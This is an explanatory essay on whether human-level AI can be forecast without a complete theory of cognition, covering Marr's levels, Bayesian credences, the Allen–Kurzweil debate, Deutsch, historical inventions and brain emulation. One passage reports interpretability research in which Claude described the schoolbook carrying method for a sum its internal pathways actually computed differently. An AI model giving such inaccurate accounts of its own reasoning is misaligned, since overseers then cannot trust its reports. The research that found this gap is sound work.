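# Justifying forecasts of human-level AI without a complete theory of human cognition

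## Human-level AI, theories of cognition and what a forecast claims

Human-level AI is a machine that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People have argued about the prospect since at least Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and governments and companies now make plans that depend on whether and when such a machine will exist. Nobody has a complete scientific account of how people think. Psychologists and neuroscientists can explain a fair amount about particular abilities, but much less about how someone gets a joke or comes up with a new experiment. Anyone who forecasts human-level AI is therefore predicting that a machine will match something no one can yet fully explain, and it is fair to ask whether that can be reasonable. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "human-level", "understanding the mind" and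 "AI is coming".

### What counts as human-level

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) counts an AI as human-level if it is "at least as intelligent as an average human". This assumes a single measure of intelligence that applies to both people and machines. Chalmers acknowledges that many researchers doubt such a measure exists, and he later rebuilds his argument on particular cognitive capacities, such as programming ability, which can be compared across systems without a general scale.

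Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, define human-level AI without relying on a general scale, as systems that "match or exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is safer to reason with, but it is still somewhat imprecise. "Virtually all" lets a machine qualify despite a few gaps. "Humans" could mean typical adults or the best specialists in each field, so a system that drafts contracts better than most people but worse than a practising lawyer would meet the first standard and fail the second. Some of the current disagreement over whether machines have already reached human level comes from this ambiguity.

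Both definitions are based on performance. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is to be measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. He sets aside whether the machine is conscious or "really" understands anything, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. Defining human-level AI by performance also lets forecasters at least state what would make a forecast come true before they know how people think. They couldn't do that if human-level AI had to think the way people do.

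"Human-level" is a slightly misleading name. Shulman and Bostrom remark in a footnote that uniform human-level performance is unlikely, because software is already superhuman in many fields. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic generations ago, for example, and will keep that advantage as they improve elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom make an exception for close brain emulation, a simulation of a brain's internal processes faithful enough to reproduce its behaviour, presumably including its slow arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, likewise describes existing systems' abilities as "jagged", meaning that the same system does very well on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks. The first human-level machine will therefore probably be far above human level in most respects by the time its weakest abilities reach that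 level.

### What a theory of cognition would contain

It is less obvious what it would take to understand the mind. The standard answer comes from the vision scientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one must understand an information-processing device to understand it completely. His example is a supermarket cash register.

At the most abstract level, which Marr calls computational theory, one says what the device does and why. The register adds. Why does it add prices together, when it might have multiplied them? Because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

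- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Splitting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference to the total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the shopper having spent zero.

It is a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition, so at this level one can derive the operation from the job.

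The middle level, representation and algorithm, covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes with them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works well with Arabic or binary numerals, but arithmetic with Roman numerals is difficult. The bottom level is hardware, the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in the register. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

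Marr held that the levels of analysis are only loosely coupled and that each allows a wide choice. Someone who knows that a cash register adds can predict every total it will print without knowing whether it has gears or transistors inside.

A theory of cognition is an explanation of how human thinking works, detailed enough to specify what the brain computes, by what procedure, and in what physical parts. It is complete if it covers all of thinking. Today's theories are partial because they cover only some abilities, and often also because they address only one or two of those three levels. A partial theory need not be weak. For example, a suitable mixture of three primary colours will match any colour, and the explanation is mostly physical, because human eyes have three types of cone cell. But a physical explanation is not enough for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems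 to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation is presumably a network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two equally plausible solid shapes the drawing could depict.

Marr's own work shows that researchers can be wrong about how the brain does a task while having, as far as they could tell, a correct account of what the task is. In 1976, Marr and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for how the brain combines the images from two eyes to perceive depth. Perceptual experiments persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed another, which Marr thought roughly right. They kept the same computational theory throughout.

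Nobody has a complete theory of the mind, but people do know some useful things about it. Anyone who thinks forecasts must wait for a theory of cognition should therefore specify how much theory is needed, and at which level.

### How present systems are made

Engineers train today's AI systems rather than deriving them from a theory of cognition or writing their skills by hand. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, the network receives an example, such as a passage of text, and produces an output. A learning procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report*,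 this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or answers in mathematics and programming that they can check for correctness. The model develops whatever internal procedures reduce the error or earn the reward. Developers can read every weight but cannot tell what those procedures are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its own developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

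In Marr's terms, the developers know the hardware exactly and chose the training objective themselves. What they mostly lack is the middle level.

### Four claims that people run together

A sentence like "human-level AI is coming" can carry any of these claims, or all of them at once:

1. Human-level AI is possible. Nothing in the nature of machines or of thinking rules it out.
2. Human-level AI will come, at some time or other. This is the arrival forecast.
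3. Human-level AI will come by a stated year, usually with a probability attached. This is a dated forecast.
4. We know how to build human-level AI. Somebody could set out the steps today.

A dated forecast implies the arrival forecast, which in turn implies possibility, but neither implication holds in reverse. Know-how also implies possibility, but it does not imply arrival, since people can know how to build a thing and never build it. Chalmers allows for this with "defeaters", his term for disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The arrival forecast also does not imply that anyone has the know-how now, because somebody may find the missing idea later.

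Chalmers's position in 2010 shows how differently one person can answer the four. Chalmers wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. These views are consistent, and it would be a mistake to quote the remark about algorithms as a prediction that human-level AI would never arrive. Similarly, a missed date says little about whether the machine will eventually arrive. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine (one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity) by 2000. No such machine existed by then, which refuted the date but did little to weaken the forecast that one would arrive.

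A loft conversion shows why the evidence for these claims also has to be sorted by which claim it bears on. Suppose a couple want to turn the loft of their terraced house into a bedroom. Their neighbours have already done so in an identical house, which is excellent evidence that the conversion is possible and almost no evidence that this couple will do it. A signed contract and a paid deposit are good evidence that it will happen. If the builder usually runs two months late, that affects the likely completion date but has little bearing on whether the room will be built. The couple's ignorance of carpentry shows that they don't know how to do the work themselves, but it gives no reason to doubt that they will have the bedroom.

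### Credence, and how evidence moves it

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and Chalmers uses the word in this sense for the forecast about 2100. Credences in the four claims constrain one another. A coherent forecaster cannot give arrival by 2040 a higher credence than arrival by 2100, any dated forecast a higher credence than arrival at some time, or arrival a higher credence than possibility.

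The rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a claim's odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

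Say the couple have a credence of 0.2 that the loft will be finished by Christmas, and then scaffolding goes up in September. Going by what the builder's past customers tell them, scaffolding is up by September in 90% of jobs that finish by Christmas and 30% of jobs that don't.

The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The posterior odds are therefore 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43.

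The same scaffolding is not evidence for or against the claim that the couple could do the conversion themselves. With a builder under contract, the scaffolding would have gone up in September whether they could or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Evidence can therefore change the odds of one claim without changing the odds of another. Similarly, a striking new AI system has one likelihood ratio for the claim that human-level AI will come by 2035 and a different one for the claim that anyone understands how to build it.

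The couple didn't need to know carpentry to do the calculation, because the arithmetic of Bayes' rule is the same whether or not the probabilities come from a theory of the mechanism. They based their probabilities on a series of similar jobs. Forecasters of human-level AI have no earlier arrivals to count, so they have to justify their priors and likelihood ratios in other ways, and most of the disagreement is about those justifications.

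### The strongest systems in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reported that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. METR scores each task by how long human testers took to complete it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of task leading models could complete had doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and that the updated plot, which added far longer tasks, still showed some abilities improving exponentially. Models did less well at work that calls for judgment than at coding. They designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they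 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

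## Whether a mind must be understood before it can be built

People who doubt forecasts of human-level AI often argue that engineers can't build a mind until scientists can explain one. If so, anyone who forecasts human-level AI is also forecasting a breakthrough in psychology and neuroscience. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known version of this argument in October 2011, in a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, a point at which machines so far exceed human abilities that nobody can predict what follows.

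### The argument of Allen and Greaves

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it was a very long way off. Kurzweil relied on his "law of accelerating returns", a generalisation that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves replied that this is only an observation about the past, and that faster computers would not be enough without much cleverer software. Their strongest claim was that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

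AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, lays out the essay as premises and a conclusion. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as the right hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent to a brain from scratch.
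3. A detailed understanding of the brain is unlikely by 2045.
4. Duplicating a brain is unlikely by 2045, because a scan does not give a working model unless somebody knows how the scanned parts behave.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from doing so and is not speeding up enough.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves reject only the forecast that human-level AI will arrive by a particular date. People who cite them to show that it will never arrive are claiming more than they did.

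Allen and Greaves expect slow progress mainly because of what they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it, so each step is harder than the last. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, Allen and Greaves say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. They add that the big advances come irregularly. Nobody could have predicted when researchers would discover long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together) or the organisation of parts of the cortex in columns, which are both examples in the AI Impacts summary.

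### How the premises hold up

Human-level AI still needs software as well as hardware, but the two are less separate than they seemed in 2011. Training uses computing power to produce software that nobody wrote, so faster hardware can lead to better software, though it doesn't guarantee it.

The list of sources for the software is complete, but only because "from scratch" covers everything that is neither brain science nor copying, including designs found by a learning procedure or by simulated evolution. This makes the premise safe, but it means that the claim that nobody will build an equivalent from scratch has to rule out all of these methods. The sentence about "prior scientific understanding" would settle the matter if it were true, since nobody could then build from scratch without the science. But the complexity brake does not support that sentence. It is a reason to think understanding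 will come slowly, and a person could accept it completely while doubting that builders need the understanding.

Researchers probably won't have a detailed understanding of the brain or a complete theory of cognition by 2045, but the argument for this is less rigorous than it looks. AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves don't measure how fast brain science is moving or how far it has to go, and slow progress over a long distance doesn't by itself rule out arrival by a particular date. Allen and Greaves also say that Kurzweil's timetable requires rapid progress on "every facet of the human brain", which is a demanding requirement. Variation among neurons belongs to the hardware level, the lowest of Marr's three. Researchers might work out what procedure a patch of cortex carries out without understanding its cells in detail.

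Allen and Greaves compare duplicating a brain to simulating a bird's flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their remark that a full diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because one must also know how the parts work together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Both have a point, because they have different kinds of understanding in mind. Someone simulating a brain would have to know how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, but not why a hundred billion of them, wired together, can understand a joke. So brain emulation needs a good deal of science, but not a complete theory of cognition.

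The premise about building from scratch has held up least well. It rested partly on the claim that AI research was not improving exponentially, but METR has found exponential improvement on at least one broad measure, the length of tasks that models can complete. Developers achieved this without a detailed science of the brain. The conclusion could still turn out to be true, since 2045 is almost two decades away, but it has lost much of its support.

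### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied to the complaint that his law is not a physical law by arguing that thermodynamics also describes regularities that emerge from unpredictable parts. A gas as a whole behaves very predictably, even though nobody can predict where one molecule will go. He argued that price and performance likewise follow smooth trends even though individual technology projects are unpredictable. He answered the complaint that such trends hold "until they don't" by arguing that a trend can outlast any one method. As engineers in the 1950s neared the limit of how far they could shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew.

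The gas comparison is weaker than Kurzweil suggests. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and physicists can derive its average behaviour from how the molecules behave. Technology has far fewer projects, which copy one another and compete for the same money, so forecasters can only use the historical record to establish that average progress is smooth. Kurzweil's record is mostly about computing power, whereas Allen and Greaves were worried about software.

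Kurzweil wanted researchers to study types of neurons and functional modules and borrow methods from them. He said he was not proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what its parts do. His main disagreement with Allen and Greaves was over how much there is to understand. They had said that every structure and neural circuit is unique. Kurzweil replied that this is impossible, because such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to write down and the genome is far too small to hold it.

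The figures are worth checking:

- **The genome.** It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* reports Kurzweil's figure as about 800 million, which is close enough.
- **The wiring.** Kurzweil counts 100 trillion connections. To record where one connection leads, a list must pick out one neuron from about 86 billion, which takes 37 bits. The full list is then 100 trillion × 37 bits, or about 460 trillion bytes. His "hundreds of trillions" is right.
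- **The ratio.** The wiring list is about 600,000 times as long as the genome.

Kurzweil's figures for the compressed genome are much less reliable. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes him as saying that lossless compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he puts the useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Lossless compression must allow the original to be recovered exactly, and programs designed for DNA shorten a human genome by only about a fifth, far short of Kurzweil's factor of sixteen. Counting only functional DNA gives a figure nearer to 50 million. If a tenth of the genome is functional, a common sort of estimate, that comes to 75 million bytes. Kurzweil also estimated that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain, which at 25 bytes a line would be 25 million bytes.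 His reply to Allen and Greaves doesn't depend on these figures, because even the uncompressed genome is hundreds of thousands of times too small to list the brain's connections.

The brain therefore can't be a collection of trillions of separately specified circuits. Genes must set up repeated patterns and rules of growth, with chance and experience filling in the rest. Kurzweil accepts that experience adds a great deal of information, but notes that AI systems can learn from experience too.

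But it doesn't follow that the brain is simple enough to reverse-engineer fairly soon, as Kurzweil wanted to show. The biologist P. Z. Myers, in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), called the inference from genome to brain complexity bogus and complained that Kurzweil had no method for the reverse engineering. Myers expected a long, hard slog through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development. A genome's length leaves out everything that the living cell and the growing embryo contribute. More generally, a short answer can be very hard to find. Someone trying to guess a forgotten twelve-character password might still be at it centuries later. The genome limits the length of the inborn part of the design, but we can infer very little from that about how much time people will need to find a design that works.

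### Deutsch's missing philosophy and Bach's missing regularities

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks human-level AI still requires progress in philosophy. His essay "Creative Blocks" (Oxford Martin School, 2012, abridged) first argues that human-level AI must be possible. By the universality of computation, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in any desired detail, and brains are physical objects. Yet Deutsch held that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that in 2012 nobody was any better at programming a human-level AI than Alan Turing would have been.

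Deutsch thinks people differ from other programs in being able to create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that they do this by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess. That ability is hard to specify to a programmer. A customer who wants a program to convert temperatures can list the correct outputs, but one who could list the acceptable explanations of dark matter would already have thought of them, so the program would not produce anything new. Deutsch argues that trial and error won't help either, because only judges who can think can tell whether a program thinks. Programmers therefore need an account of how explanations are created before they can write the program. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he concluded that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training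 a program to meet it.

In the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one commenter objected that people can check an explanation of dark matter against existing data without having thought of it themselves, so a program could propose hypotheses and discard those that fail. Another replied that this works only if the program can find reasonable hypotheses quickly, since there are far too many possible hypotheses to test one by one. That seems right, but it makes the barrier a matter of search quality rather than philosophy, and engineers can improve searches without a theory of creativity.

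Deutsch's own account of human origins also counts against the strict version of his claim. He says that evolution produced thinking once, and it did so without any philosophical understanding of thinking. When he considers evolving a thinking program from a population of ape-like ones, he objects mainly that it would create vast suffering if it succeeded. This objection, though a good reason not to try the method, gives no reason to think it would fail.

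Deutsch has since accepted a test that a trained system could pass. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports an exchange from September 2025 in which Sam Altman of OpenAI asked him about a future model, "GPT-8", that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so. Deutsch agreed that it would count as generally intelligent. If a trained model ever did this, developers would not have needed to abandon training after all. This reduces his argument to a serious doubt about whether training works as well when nobody can score the output. METR's finding that models do less well on work that calls for judgment gives the doubt some support.

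In *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, Grace (2016) reports that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach thought people must understand both mental representations and the overall architecture of a mind before they can build human-level AI. He estimated that around 12 to 200 regularities remained to be understood, each on the scale of backpropagation, the method for working out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. He based this estimate on the gaps that researchers already know about and on the complexity of the genome.

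The estimate is bold, and it is useful because it is specific enough to dispute. But the top of the range is almost seventeen times the bottom. If researchers found one regularity a year, the work would take between twelve and two hundred years, and nobody knows the actual rate. The genome can't narrow the range much, just as it couldn't help Kurzweil, because it limits the size of the inborn design without showing how many separate ideas the design contains.

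Deutsch makes a similar argument from the genome but reaches a more hopeful estimate, that a single idea might be all that is missing. He says humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the ability must come from the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The forum discussion includes an objection to this. Suppose intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three. The species then differ by one ingredient, but someone starting from nothing needs all four. Deutsch's inference works only if engineers can already reproduce everything a chimpanzee's brain does.

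Bach later softened a little. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, he found it fascinating that predicting how text continues had been enough to solve so many problems that had eluded researchers, though he still thought something was missing.

### Engines and aeroplanes, reactors and lasers

Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The design relied on the fact that air exerts pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated in the previous century, but nobody had a theory of how heat becomes work. James Watt later made the engine burn far less fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. Sadi Carnot published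 the first general theory of such engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine was at work.

The Wright brothers are a more instructive case, because it is easy to exaggerate their ignorance. They had no adequate theory of why a wing produces lift. They did have a formula for how much lift to expect:

lift = k × S × V² × C

The Wright brothers calculated lift as kSV²C, where S is the wing's area, V is its speed through the air, C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air pressure. When their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and measured C for up to two hundred model wings. They also concluded that the accepted value of k, 0.005, should be about 0.0033, which by itself lowers the predicted lift by about a third. When they flew in December 1903, they had good measurements of lift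 but could hardly explain why wings produce it.

Other technologies could be built only after the theory was understood. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The average number of further splittings that each one causes is called k. If k is 0.9, after a hundred rounds there are only about three splittings for every hundred thousand in the first round, and the reactor produces no useful power. If k is even slightly above 1, the reaction grows. Enrico Fermi's team reached that point in Chicago in December 1942 by stacking hundreds of tons of very pure graphite with tens of tons of uranium. No one would have built such a stack on a guess. Physicists knew what to build because they understood fission and had measured k in a series of smaller stacks.

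The laser also depended on earlier theory. Albert Einstein described the underlying process, in which light prompts an excited atom to emit more light of the same kind, in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960. A laser needs more atoms in a high-energy state than in a lower one. This doesn't happen in matter left to settle at any ordinary temperature, so somebody had to know that the condition was worth creating.

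What makes the difference, I'd suggest on behalf of anyone drawing the comparison, is whether a bad version works a little.

Theory matters most where builders have nothing to improve on until nearly everything is right, or where each attempt is ruinously expensive. Most failed lasers, for example, give no laser light at all. But a leaky steam engine still pumps some water, and a poor wing still gives a reading in a wind tunnel, so a builder can compare two versions and keep the better one.

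By that standard, trained AI looks much more like the steam engine, because a slightly better set of weights produces a slightly smaller error, and developers can test small models cheaply before they pay for large ones. But the error they measure may not keep tracking the ability they want. Deutsch's argument implies that it won't, because nobody can score progress towards a new explanation until somebody has it. If he is right, some part of human thinking is like the laser, and steady improvement elsewhere wouldn't bring developers any closer to reproducing it.

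### What trained systems add

Until recently, the case for building without understanding had to rely on engines and aeroplanes, but AI itself now provides examples. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue with language models. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand and can see what any piece of its code does, but developers "grow" a language model by training it and cannot inspect it in the same way. According to the supplement, AI has advanced in recent years through this method and not through a deeper understanding of intelligence, which researchers had sought for years without success.

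Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, says much the same in his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He describes signs that models are aware of their situation as a symptom of something "fiendishly complex" inside them, which people can neither fully explain nor predict.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in 2025 on how Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the one. No one had programmed the two pathways, and Claude's own description would not have revealed them. The researchers also said that their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed hours to understand the result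 for a prompt of a few dozen words. Addition was Marr's example of a task that anyone can specify completely, yet the developers had to search for Claude's algorithm after the model was already using it.

Developers have trained models to translate, write programs and hold conversations without first having a science of how people do these things. This refutes the general principle that software for a cognitive ability requires such a science, but it doesn't show that the same approach will reach every human ability.

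Defenders of Allen and Greaves can reasonably reply that a theory of learning is still a theory. Developers have learned a lot about which designs train well. Somebody had to discover backpropagation, and Bach may be right that more discoveries of that size are needed. But this objection is much weaker than the original. Developers now need to understand how to make a system learn, and the variety of neurons in the brain has no obvious bearing on how quickly they can gain that understanding. Much of their knowledge also resembles the Wrights' tables of lift, in that they know what works, and often roughly how well, but not why.

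A more worrying reply is that building something without understanding it may leave gaps that nobody can foresee. Carnot noted that people had often asked whether there was any limit to how far they could improve the steam engine. A century of successful engine-building had not settled the question when he showed that there was a limit, set by the temperatures between which the engine works. Developers of AI are in a similar position today. They can see that models keep improving, but they have no theory to predict whether or where training will stop working.

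People have also been poor at guessing which abilities AI will gain together. Allen and Greaves pointed out that the AI of 2011 could not infer that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance. In the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a commenter suspected that human-level AI would be close by the time AI could do this. Language models now make that inference easily, yet the same models can fail at tasks that look simpler. The remaining gaps may therefore close sooner than forecasters expect, or may be in abilities nobody thought to check.

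### Understanding enough to forecast

Builders and forecasters need different kinds of understanding, and having one does not guarantee having the other. Ernest Rutherford knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive when, in 1933, he dismissed the idea of getting power from it as moonshine. Fermi's reactor ran nine years later. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Rutherford's and Wright's expertise didn't tell them how soon the remaining problems would be solved.

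A forecaster needs evidence about whether builders will get what they need, by whatever route. The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let A be the arrival of human-level AI by some chosen year, and let T be the completion of a theory of cognition by the same year. Then:

P(A) = P(A given T) × P(T) + P(A given no T) × P(no T)

Suppose a forecaster is as pessimistic about brain science as Allen and Greaves, gives T a credence of 0.05, and thinks human-level AI would follow from the theory with a probability of 0.8. If nobody can build human-level AI without the theory, the credence in its arrival is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If there is instead a 0.3 chance of building it without the theory, the credence rises to 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.33. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the forecast depends far more on whether builders can manage without the theory than on how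 fast brain science is moving.

There is good reason to put the chance that training will produce human-level AI without a complete theory of human cognition well above zero, given the success of trained systems, but well below one, since no theory establishes their limits. Someone who puts it close to zero needs a specific reason to expect that training will stop short. Ignorance of how people think isn't enough, because developers trained machines to translate and write programs when nobody knew how people do either.

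## Arguments from the brain and from evolution

Even if developers can build human-level AI without a theory of cognition, a forecaster needs some reason to think they will succeed. Two well-known arguments provide one, and both start from the fact that human intelligence exists. The emulation argument is that engineers will be able to copy the brain. The evolutionary argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers uses both to support the claim that human-level AI will arrive "before long", by which he means within centuries.

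### Copying a brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless a defeater such as a disaster or a ban gets in the way.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that brains are different. A dualist, who thinks the mind is partly non-physical, might disagree. But if a non-physical consciousness merely accompanied brain activity, it wouldn't affect the brain's behaviour, and an emulation would still reproduce that behaviour. The objection therefore requires a non-physical mind that changes what neurons do, in ways no machine could imitate. Chalmers is sympathetic to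 some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this kind. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, which seems fair. Neuroscientists have not found neurons that break physical laws, but they have observed only a tiny share of neurons at work.

The third premise is close to true by definition, because human-level AI is defined by what a machine can do, and an emulated brain would behave roughly as the original does. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks a copy of the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. The arrival forecast doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns only performance.

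The capacity to emulate a brain is much more doubtful. Chalmers expects it mainly because he thinks a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, which is close to Deutsch's argument from the universality of computation. Several contributors to a journal symposium on his paper objected, and Awret (2012) summarised their positions in *Introduction*. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield accepted that replacing neurons with artificial parts is conceptually plausible but thought it meaningless in reality. The AI researcher Francis Heylighen held that a brain is inseparable from its immediate environment.

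In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers said that engineers can simulate a body and its surroundings too, though this takes more resources. He answered the worry about complexity mostly by allowing plenty of time. He thought it more than likely that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for bodies and environments. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

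Chalmers also said that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, since researchers could work out the theory later by experimenting on the emulation. In Marr's terms, they would copy the hardware and get the algorithm along with it. But researchers cannot copy every detail of the brain, and they need science to know which details they can safely omit.

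Researchers who don't know which details of the brain matter have to simulate more of them, which takes far more computation. By the figures that Shulman and Bostrom use, a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. A model that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million, and one that also divides the cell into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, the total ranges from about 10^14 to about 10^21 operations per second.

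### How far emulation has got

The fullest recent survey is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025). It uses "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. In its terms, a simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

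Building an emulation requires a wiring map of the brain (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues compared five species:

| Species | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Eye control and responses to visual motion |
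| Fruit fly | Complete maps | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1% | Detailed pieces of cortex with inferred wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny local samples from patients | Very simplified runs near full scale |

The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain. The roundworm is perhaps a more sobering case, because it has only about 300 neurons and nobody has recorded the activity of 90% of them at once, even though researchers published its first wiring map in 1986.

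Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion. The mouse figure matches the low end of a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, reported by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, that having people check the tracing of a mouse's neurons would cost $7–21 billion. These costs should fall further because newer software makes far fewer tracing errors.

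Recording neural activity is harder to scale up than mapping the brain's structure. Researchers can take as long as they like to map a preserved brain, but they have to record from a living one, and physical limits make it very hard to follow every neuron in a mammal. They will therefore have to infer what many neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. It is also unknown which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits may be essential, but most models leave them out.

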